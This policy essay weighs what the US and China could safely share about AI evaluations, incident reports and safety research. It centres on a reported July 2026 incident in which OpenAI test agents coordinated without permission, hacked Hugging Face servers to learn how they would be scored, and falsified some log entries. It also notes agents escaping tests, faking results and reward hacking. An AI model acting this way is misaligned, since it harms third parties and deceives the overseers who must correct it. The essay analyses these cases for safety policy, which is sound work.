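Evaluations are harder to share than verification research or protocols because they are meant to discover something new about a model, and the methods for bringing out a model's abilities overlap with the methods for improving them. Verification research develops ways to check a claim, such as a laboratory's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. The two sides can agree beforehand what to check and keep everything else private. Protocols record good practice that both sides already know.

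The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not measure any leaks. They rated the risk that evaluations would advance the rival, which realists fear most, as only "minimal to moderate". Evaluations got their worst rating for exposing other secrets. Two governments could avoid most of that risk by leaving hacking and biological weapons out of the tests, but the argument from shared danger is strongest on those subjects.

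### Distillation through ordinary access

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. A laboratory sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It doesn't need the strong model's parameters. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading American developers forbid outsiders to distil their models.

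The accusations against Chinese laboratories began after DeepSeek released a cheap and powerful model in early 2025. OpenAI said then that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to Liu (2026) in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI wrote to a US House committee in February 2026 that Chinese firms were using "third-party routers" to get around its access restrictions.

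Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives Anthropic's breakdown: over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

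The US government had also made accusations, and on 8 September three of its security agencies issued a more detailed advisory naming six Chinese firms, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the agencies said the activity went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. That month, Anthropic raised the number of laboratories it accused to seven. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, puts a single Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the total Anthropic had alleged in February. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry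 (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's Commerce Ministry called the American advisory baseless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had used it on Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This reply leaves it unclear whether the ministry denies that the firms distilled American models or denies only that they did anything wrong. Four of the firms did not immediately answer AP's request for comment.

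The figures need some caution because they come from the accuser, Anthropic, which used the allegations to argue for export controls it has long supported. They also count exchanges, which is weak evidence of how much any Chinese model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* similarly notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

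If the allegations are even roughly right, Chinese laboratories already get American models' answers in bulk, and a joint test of a released model would add little. If the testers asked it 10,000 questions ten times each, the resulting 100,000 exchanges would be about two-thirds of the number Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek and less than 1% of the number it attributes to MiniMax. Access to an unreleased model or to a model's raw reasoning would be more valuable. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning without direct access to it, whereas a joint tester might be given that reasoning.

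### Technical ways to limit the leak

The simplest defence is to cap the number of queries. Caps have not worked well on the open market. In one case that Anthropic describes, a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary traffic. A cap should be easier for an agency to enforce, because it would know its testers and could give them only a few accounts. But a cap low enough to prevent a collection the size of DeepSeek's could also prevent the repeated runs that make a result reliable. Testers would also keep every answer they received under a cap.

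The two countries could also test models at a neutral site that neither controls. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries routinely use for sensitive visits, including escorts, staff screening and rooms where visitors can read documents on site. Washington and Beijing have not announced such a site for AI. The developer would have to bring the model's parameters there or connect the site to its own servers, and a connection might let it see the testers' questions. Visitors could still remember what they saw, and either side might tamper with the shared equipment.

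A secure enclave tries to solve the problem with a chip that encrypts the computer's working memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, which both sides compare with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the model and the testers send in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

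Anthropic and the UK's AI institute tried joint testing in 2024 with OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that Anthropic could read the testing code and the testers could see the model's architecture.

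A more realistic trial in 2026 tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, on private questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, and no model had ever processed them. The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with private questions about harmful content.

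This trial protected a real commercial model and a real secret test, but it still required a lot of trust. AVERI, the non-profit institute running the MLCommons test, knowingly accepted that it could not check whether the code Google kept closed copied the questions. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that verified the fingerprint. AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's answers, so the enclave did not stop them from keeping the answers. The largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues leave that case for future work.

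The enclave's secrecy also depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against a user. A commercial customer can reasonably assume they won't, but a Chinese institute using Google's cloud with Intel and Nvidia hardware has much less reason to, since Washington might be able to compel all three companies. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese cloud.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that would confirm which model is being tested and reveal only the result to either side. The hardware is a design, and the prototype the paper cites for such private tests used existing enclave technology instead. If the two countries developed the hardware together, each would worry about hidden backdoors and about revealing what it knows about chip design.

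A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove its model's score without showing the model. This method would rely on mathematics more than on trusted hardware. But two proposals of this kind let the developer see the whole test, which would make it easy to train the model to pass. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale.

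None of these methods handles elicitation well. Testers improve their prompts by reading the model's failed attempts, which they cannot do if they see only a score. Releasing the transcripts would leak the answers again. A sealed test therefore works much better for asking a fixed set of questions than for finding the most a model can do.

### Who tests models together now

The main joint tests take place in a network of government institutes formed in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with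 the UK as coordinator.

Its joint tests have been fairly cautious. One checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, not including the United States. A later exercise, with results in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The American and British institutes went further by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024.

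Even among these partners, the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). ISED's post names the network's members as suitable recipients of jailbreak findings. China would have to earn that trust separately. The network's guidance on testing is public, though, so if the exchange of best practices that Bessent expects with China covered only that guidance, it would give China no new information.

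## What an incident report reveals, and what can be removed from it

Two governments planning a joint test can agree beforehand on what each side will see. After an accident, they have to decide quickly what to tell each other, often before anyone knows what happened.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented case. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and intended the agents to work separately and offline. Instead, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, though no human had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reached these figures after six days at OpenAI's offices and reported them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning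 and collaboration*. OpenAI added in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### The fields of a full report

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which would make a reasonable start on a standard form. They asked which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement left out the extent of the damage, the state of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. A foreign government would want to know all three, and OpenAI's own report partly covers them.

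The table sorts these subjects by their use to a rival. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured such leaks.

| Field | In the Hugging Face case | Helps a rival prevent the same failure | Reveals abilities or weak defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and effects | Code run on 41 servers | A little | Somewhat: shows what the agents can achieve |
| Warning signs | Unauthorised messages between agents from May | A lot | Somewhat: shows how slowly the developer reacted |
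| Model and its training | Unreleased model, trained for persistence and teamwork | Somewhat | A lot: hints at how to build strong agents |
| Instructions and test conditions | Some impossible tasks, long reasoning time | A lot | Somewhat: exact settings are elicitation methods |
| Sequence of actions | Step-by-step record of the intrusion | Somewhat | A lot: serves as an attack manual |
| Agents' reasoning | Raw text written before each action | Somewhat | A lot: can train another model |
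| Failed safeguards | Monitoring absent from these tests | A lot | A lot, until the developer repairs them |
| Response and repairs | New rules for stopping a test | A lot | A little |

Failed safeguards are the hardest field of an incident report to handle, because the information that helps a rival protect itself also helps it attack. Waiting solves part of this problem, since a description of a flaw is much less dangerous once the flaw has been repaired. On 6 July, OpenAI reported one flaw to the maker of the software that the agents had exploited. It later helped the maker check repairs, and it described the flaws publicly on 26 August. Raw reasoning doesn't lose its value in the same way, because a competitor can still train on it after the flaws are fixed.

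OpenAI's choices about what to publish roughly follow this pattern. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report left out the agents' instructions, all code and the messages they had sent each other. Hugging Face had included lines of code in its account. OpenAI printed some of the messages in a shorter post the same day. It let Wijk and colleagues quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning publicly, while their private report had more than a hundred. It also removed some quantities to protect intellectual property and called one affected platform only "Organization 1". These cuts protected OpenAI from American competitors as much as from Chinese ones.

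### The Hugging Face incident at four levels of disclosure

Suppose that the United States had wanted to tell China about the incident. It could have started with a bare notice:

> AI agents that an American developer was testing entered another company's computers between 11 and 13 July. Nobody directed them to do so. The developer has stopped the test.

Such a notice could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it would reveal almost nothing except that the agents were able to break in.

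But the notice would have arrived late. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, nine days after the main attack began. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have spent those days trying to find out who was responsible. A useful channel would therefore also let the victim ask whether an intrusion came from the other side's laboratories.

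OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection partly because both had found the same stolen credentials and the same account on an outside platform. Two governments would need to compare a few identifiers like these, which reveal little about how a model works. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July and added updates as its investigation continued. Governments could also send a short notice first and update it later.

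The next version would add effects and warning signs:

> The agents ran code on 41 servers and copied some private data. In the two months before, agents had left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. Staff noticed some of this activity, but testing continued.

With this version, a Chinese laboratory could search its own records for similar activity. OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had acted on the warning signs itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them. An agent left the first message on 12 May, 60 days before the main attack. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test and the agents' improvised message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

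A report on this incident would reveal more. China would learn that American agents can work together in large numbers and that the developer had been slow to notice. Knowing the developer was slow could have helped a spy choose a target in July, but it became less useful once OpenAI had tightened its monitoring.

A version that gave the class of cause might add:

> Some test tasks were probably impossible, and the agents had a very long time to keep trying. The developer had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The monitoring that the developer used elsewhere was not running on these tests.

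Sharing incident reports is probably the best trade of the four. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. A laboratory that knew this could remove broken tasks, reward its models for stopping when a task is impossible, and extend its monitoring to internal tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

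A cautious official would want to delete the sentence about training because it suggests that training for persistence and teamwork makes agents better at breaking into computers, which would be useful to someone building a cyberweapon. But deleting it would also hide one of the more likely causes of the incident from a laboratory that trains its models in the same way. In this case, OpenAI has already published the information, so Washington could no longer keep it secret.

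Full logs would contain everything the agents did and wrote. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At only two million tokens each, the transcripts would total 2.6 billion tokens of a leading model's raw reasoning, mostly about hacking. They would be excellent material for distillation and would also show how to attack real companies.

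The logs were also hard to use. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in computing credits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Many transcripts were missing small parts, and in about 7% of them the agents had falsified some entries. A foreign government that received the most dangerous version of the report might therefore still misunderstand what had happened.

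### The same levels for a test result

Governments could use the same four levels to report how a model did in a hacking test. The results below are invented.

| Level | Example | Value for safety | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The model is above the agreed danger threshold | Shows that it needs stronger safeguards | Very small |
| Effects and warning signs | It completed 60% of the tasks and sometimes tried to reach the internet | Lets the other side compare risks and look for the same behaviour | A rough measure of the lead |
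| Class of cause | Its safeguards work less well in some languages than in English | Suggests what to repair | A hint to attackers until the repair |
| Full transcripts | Every prompt, attempt and answer | Lets others check the result | Elicitation methods, jailbreaks and training material |

A pass-or-fail result reveals little only if the two sides fix the threshold in advance. If China could choose a new threshold after each answer, it could ask whether the score was above 50%, then above 25% or 75%, and continue halving the range. Seven answers would reveal any whole-number score from 0 to 100.

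A pass or fail result is also of limited use for safety. Beijing would learn from it that an American model is dangerous, but Chinese laboratories couldn't use it to make their own models safer. They would learn much more from the class of cause, provided that their models have similar weaknesses.

Incident reports can accidentally reveal test results. OpenAI stated that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models, so it follows that at least one model had found a correct answer to each of the other 700, or 78%. This is a loose measure, because it combines every attempt by every model. But a government that classified the score and published the incident report would still have released a version of the score.

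### Removing names and restricting onward use

Aviation has decades of experience with reports that leave out who made the mistake. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same error on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

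The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, started in 1976, is meant to close that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, remove other identifying details and make many of the reports public. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, unless they involve an accident or a crime. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

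The confidentiality seems to work well. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. It is harder to show that the system has prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the decades in which flying became much safer.

Removing names would hide less in AI than in aviation. Thousands of flight crews could have made a given error, but only a few American companies could have built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a reader could often guess the developer. Aviation's protection from punishment would also be hard to copy, since no regulator has authority over both the American and Chinese governments. The two governments could at least promise not to treat each other's notices as admissions of guilt.

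Cybersecurity teams rely more on restricting what recipients may do with a report. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Recipients may not share red information with anyone else. They may share amber information with colleagues and clients who need it, though a stricter version of amber excludes clients. They may share green information with the wider security community and clear information with anyone.

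Teams in many countries use the labels, which suggests that the labels are convenient but does not show that recipients obey them. The labels have no legal force of their own.

Some discouraging evidence comes from a Microsoft programme that gives security companies early details of software flaws, under secrecy rules, so that they can prepare defences. In 2012, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In 2025, after Chinese hackers attacked its SharePoint software, Microsoft investigated whether the programme had leaked again. It then stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government, and would give them a general written description instead. Microsoft had come to rely more on removing dangerous details than on promises to keep them secret, and two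 rival governments would be wise to do the same.

### Reports that are useless, selective or false

The Hugging Face case is mostly evidence that a report can be useful even with the technical details removed. OpenAI had all the details it needed and still reacted too slowly, partly because the leaders handling the July outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. It has since decided that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A Chinese laboratory could adopt that rule without seeing any code.

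The objection is stronger when the cause is in dispute. OpenAI said a primary driver of the incident was the agents' attempts to look up solutions online, though it also discussed their interest in how the test would be scored. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring. A laboratory that had heard only about the search for solutions might hide its test answers better without addressing the larger problem, the agents' efforts to learn how they would be scored.

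Wijk and colleagues needed the logs to reach that conclusion, and they revised their report substantially after OpenAI gave them more transcripts. Someone therefore has to study the full record to write a reliable short account of the cause, but that person doesn't have to work for the rival. A trusted investigator could read the logs at the developer's offices and write the version that goes abroad.

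Governments and companies could also report only what others have already noticed. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). After outside researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent, its AI division acknowledged some unintended web browsing but denied deliberate targeting and blamed tests of other companies' models. OpenAI's record isn't much better, since it disclosed its part in the July attack only after the victim had gone public.

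METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers misbehaved, for example by escaping from a test or faking results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. A developer can still influence the result of such an investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, apart from the general scope and terms of their work. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions, but they stand by their findings.

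A false report would be more dangerous than a missing one. A government could attack a foreign network and call it an accident with a runaway agent, and a notice without details would make that lie easy to tell. If the victim is in the other country, it can compare the explanation with its own records. If the incident stayed inside one country, the other government can't check the report this way and should treat it as unverified. A report can also be false by mistake, for example if it relies on transcripts like the ones the agents altered.

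The last worry, that a report reveals a capability merely by existing, is fair for accidents that nobody outside the laboratory has noticed. A rival told only that agents had escaped from a sealed test would learn that such an escape is possible. It might also learn that the race is closer than it had thought, and in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that knowledge can lead both sides to cut safety.

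The point is much weaker for an intrusion across the border, because the victim has already seen what the agents can do. Their abilities may not stay secret for long anyway, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

### What should trigger a notice

The choice of trigger therefore determines much of what a report reveals. The US–China channel still has no public trigger, and neither government has said who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

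The attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's proposed trigger, unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, but not Chan's, which is serious physical or economic harm. The two governments would exchange many more notices under Triolo's rule, including some about break-ins the other side didn't know about. They would reveal less under Chan's rule, but might learn of a dangerous pattern only after an attack had caused serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital.

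VOA reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The distinction makes sense, but on the first day the two governments may not know whether an incident was an accident or an attack. A government that has ordered an attack is unlikely to report it, so deliberate attacks would mostly come up when a victim asked questions or when one side warned the other about criminals.

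In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether an incident might include a stolen model or a market crash. Reporting a stolen model would be awkward because American officials might well suspect China of the theft and, if they were right, the notice would alert China that they had discovered it.

Triolo's trigger covers access to systems in the United States or China, so it also leaves out incidents in other countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records. The trigger would not have required Washington to tell Beijing about this incident, even though a Chinese laboratory could have had the same failure.

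Triolo expects the channel to need some technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutes. Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. The two governments could do that with the Hugging Face case, which is old and already public. If each side wrote a bare notice about it and they compared the two, they would soon find out whether they agree on what counts as an incident.

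## Which safety research also raises capabilities

Safety research is more widely useful than test results and incident reports, which describe particular models. A method that makes one model safer will often work on a rival's model too, and may also make that model more capable.

### How an alignment method became a selling point

The best-known case of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers worried about safety helped develop it to align models with what people intend. People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

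*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that after OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, people preferred the trained model's answers to those of an ordinary GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the ordinary GPT-3 with 175 billion. Such a method would be very useful to a laboratory that is short of chips.

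Some of this usefulness was already in GPT-3, though. When the researchers put a few examples in its prompt, people preferred the trained model's answers only 71% of the time. These preferences also measure how helpful an answer is, which isn't quite the same as how much a model can do.

Researchers still disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020, arguing that RLHF made little difference to companies' income at the time because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A reader replying to the post attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of research investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. RLHF made models much more pleasant to use, so it probably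 had at least some effect on sales.

A realist would care less about the total gain than about who gained most. OpenAI published its method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so Chinese laboratories could use it too, and for different ends. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that RLHF can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as to follow values that Americans support.

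### Attempts to measure the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which are standard question sets on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They then combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

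Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the models are in the same order, and −100% means the order is reversed. They counted anything below 40% as low. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

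| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Being right about how confident to be | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

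Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

These numbers are less useful than they look for deciding what to share with China. The study measured whether more capable models get better safety scores, while the fear about spillover is that safety work makes models more capable. The strongly negative correlation in the bottom row, for example, only means that more capable models know more about weapons. It doesn't show that research on weapons knowledge is safe to share.

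The 2024 study also tested models that are now far behind, including Llama 3. It left out research on models' inner workings and on hidden backdoors because those areas lacked established benchmarks. Its results can go out of date, too. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs once measured something distinct, but by 2024 they mostly measured general ability.

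A more direct experiment would measure a model's safety and capability before and after applying a safety method to it. The comparison of the two versions of GPT-3 comes close. An agency could ask for such an experiment before members share a new method, at least where the test is safe to run.

The agency would then need a rule for deciding whether to share a technique. Sheehan (2026) offers a rough one in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but safety has no common unit. A model that refuses dangerous requests more often, for example, may be no less likely to escape from a test. The 2% gain in capability also matters more to a realist if American laboratories already use the technique, because sharing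 it would then raise only China's capabilities.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator deciding how much of a laboratory's computing power to reserve for safety research before knowing how well that research will work. Committing to a fixed share has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. In that case, how much the regulator can reserve depends on the size of the spillover. Gan assumes the spillovers, so the model can't be used to estimate how large they really are.

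Gan also notes that it is easier to see how much computing power a laboratory uses than to tell safety research from capability research. This would be a problem for an agency whose members had agreed to share safety research. A member could request capability research by calling it safety research, or withhold safety research by calling it capability research.

### What a rival would gain from each kind of research

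The ratings below are judgements about capability spillover, and the last column lists other dangers.

| Research | Main gain to a rival | Spillover | Other danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Ways to check claims about AI | Low | May expose details of chips |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft | Low | Details of a real system help thieves |
| Misuse classifiers | Filters for harmful requests | Low | Can help with censorship |
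| Detecting deception | Warning that a model is untrustworthy | Low | May reveal what unreleased models do |
| Interpretability | Understanding of how models work | Usually low, sometimes high | Few |
| Detecting reward hacking | Better training for agents | Moderate | May reveal training methods |
| Alignment training | Models that do what users want | High | Can instil any values |
| Tests for weapons-related knowledge | A measure of progress towards a weapon | Moderate | Exposes weapons knowledge |

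Verification gets a low rating because a method for proving how much computing power went into a model doesn't improve the model. But Bucknall and colleagues mention formal methods, which use mathematics to check how a system behaves and could uncover properties its developers didn't know about. A partner could also build a secret way to fake compliance into a verification method. Developing the methods openly, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make that harder.

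Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who steals them has the model. Bucknall and colleagues think countries could write common standards for protecting weights, as they have done for encryption while keeping their own systems secret. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn against discussing how a particular laboratory protects its weights, because a listener could use the details to break in. Countries can follow both pieces of advice. Better security in China would hinder American spies, but it would also help keep Chinese models away from criminals.

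Misuse classifiers screen requests and answers for harmful content. They don't make a model more capable, and they sometimes block harmless requests. But governments disagree about what counts as misuse. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a better filter for bomb-making instructions might also become a better filter for political speech.

Methods for detecting deception mostly act as an alarm. Guest and Williams think that anomaly detection, the wider field of looking for unusual behaviour, is unlikely to spread dangerous abilities. False alarms can even slow a system down. Guest and Williams also cite a useful finding that gives a rival little to build on: language models that researchers had made deceptive stayed deceptive after standard safety training.

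Research on reward hacking is harder to classify. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the test. A developer that can detect this can give its agents better feedback and so train them to do harder work. Research on supervising models that are better than their supervisors is also hard to classify. Ren and colleagues found that two datasets used in that field had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability, and they argued that many of the field's methods were really ways of improving performance.

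RAND says interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases, which would especially help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips. Guest and Williams think it also contributed to models that can handle longer texts. These few cases don't show that most interpretability papers do much to raise capabilities, but nobody can easily tell beforehand which ones will. Reviewing each paper would therefore be more useful than a rule for the whole field.

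Experts disagree most about alignment training. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls on both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control, which it does not consider a lasting competitive advantage. Guest and Williams would be more careful about sharing improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because these make models both safer and more capable. The history of RLHF supports them, at least in the short run. But some alignment work makes models less capable. For example, training a model to avoid seeking money or influence could make it worse at tasks that require them.

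Guest and Williams distinguish tests for offensive abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, from tests for evasive abilities, which help an AI system escape human oversight. They would share technical details only about tests for evasive abilities, because the methods used to elicit an offensive ability could show a rival how to produce it, while a rival could hardly use an AI system's escape as a weapon. They add that a country may prefer a rival not to know how good the rival's own offensive systems are, since uncertainty makes an attack harder to plan.

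The distinction looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped their test partly by hacking. A method for testing whether agents can escape may therefore also help developers build agents that are better at hacking. Guest and Williams had already acknowledged that tests of whether models can copy themselves could help developers build more capable agents.

Sheehan is more willing to discuss tests for offensive capabilities. He thinks exchanging ways to test for new dangers, including the ability to discover new pathogens, could be one of the most valuable results of US–China talks. He accepts that learning to test for an ability is sometimes close to learning to build it, and he would settle for broader discussion if technical exchange looked too risky. These tests address a larger danger than most safer topics do, so an agency that refused to discuss them at all would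 give up a lot.

### Choosing topics for talks

Guest and Williams wrote their brief for track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between private citizens such as academics and former officials. They want to avoid spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or revealing how good a country's systems are. Their basic test is whether a topic requires technical details or information about capabilities that isn't public.

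Participants could discuss many topics that raise little concern about advancing capabilities, including how companies should arrange outside audits, whether one regulator or several should oversee AI, which risks need international rules, and how to stop dangerous models from reaching third countries. They could also review published research on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Among technical subjects, the brief recommends anomaly detection, methods for discouraging power-seeking, and the safety of many AI systems interacting.

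Guest and Williams thought research on multi-agent safety was unlikely to advance capabilities because it concerns the interactions between systems. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. This assessment may also need another look, because developers in 2026 train agents to work in teams, and a better understanding of how agents cooperate could make those teams more capable.

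Participants can leak information without disclosing any technical details. If an American participant says that a company has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, Chinese participants may conclude that the models are close to having it. A sudden increase in precautions, or a speaker's special interest in biological weapons, could give the same impression. That impression could be wrong and still do as much harm.

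These rules make talks fairly safe by leaving out some of the most useful information. Guest and Williams acknowledge that discussions would often be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased models. They don't say how to weigh that benefit against the risk of leaking information. They also don't cover espionage against attendees, which may be a bigger danger than the topics discussed.

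RAND also prefers non-technical subjects, such as risk management and the thresholds at which a model needs more safeguards. It notes that the United States could learn from China here, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. Unofficial talks can at least do preparatory work for governments. *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) says that Brookings' long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University has explored new issues before the two governments had settled positions on them, though Brookings is assessing its own work here.

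### An AI counterpart to the permissive action link

A more ambitious idea is to find an AI version of the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. RAND draws the comparison because the United States once shared the PAL concept with Moscow to make both countries safer. RAND does not propose a particular device for AI, and it warns that technical help could also advance Chinese capabilities.

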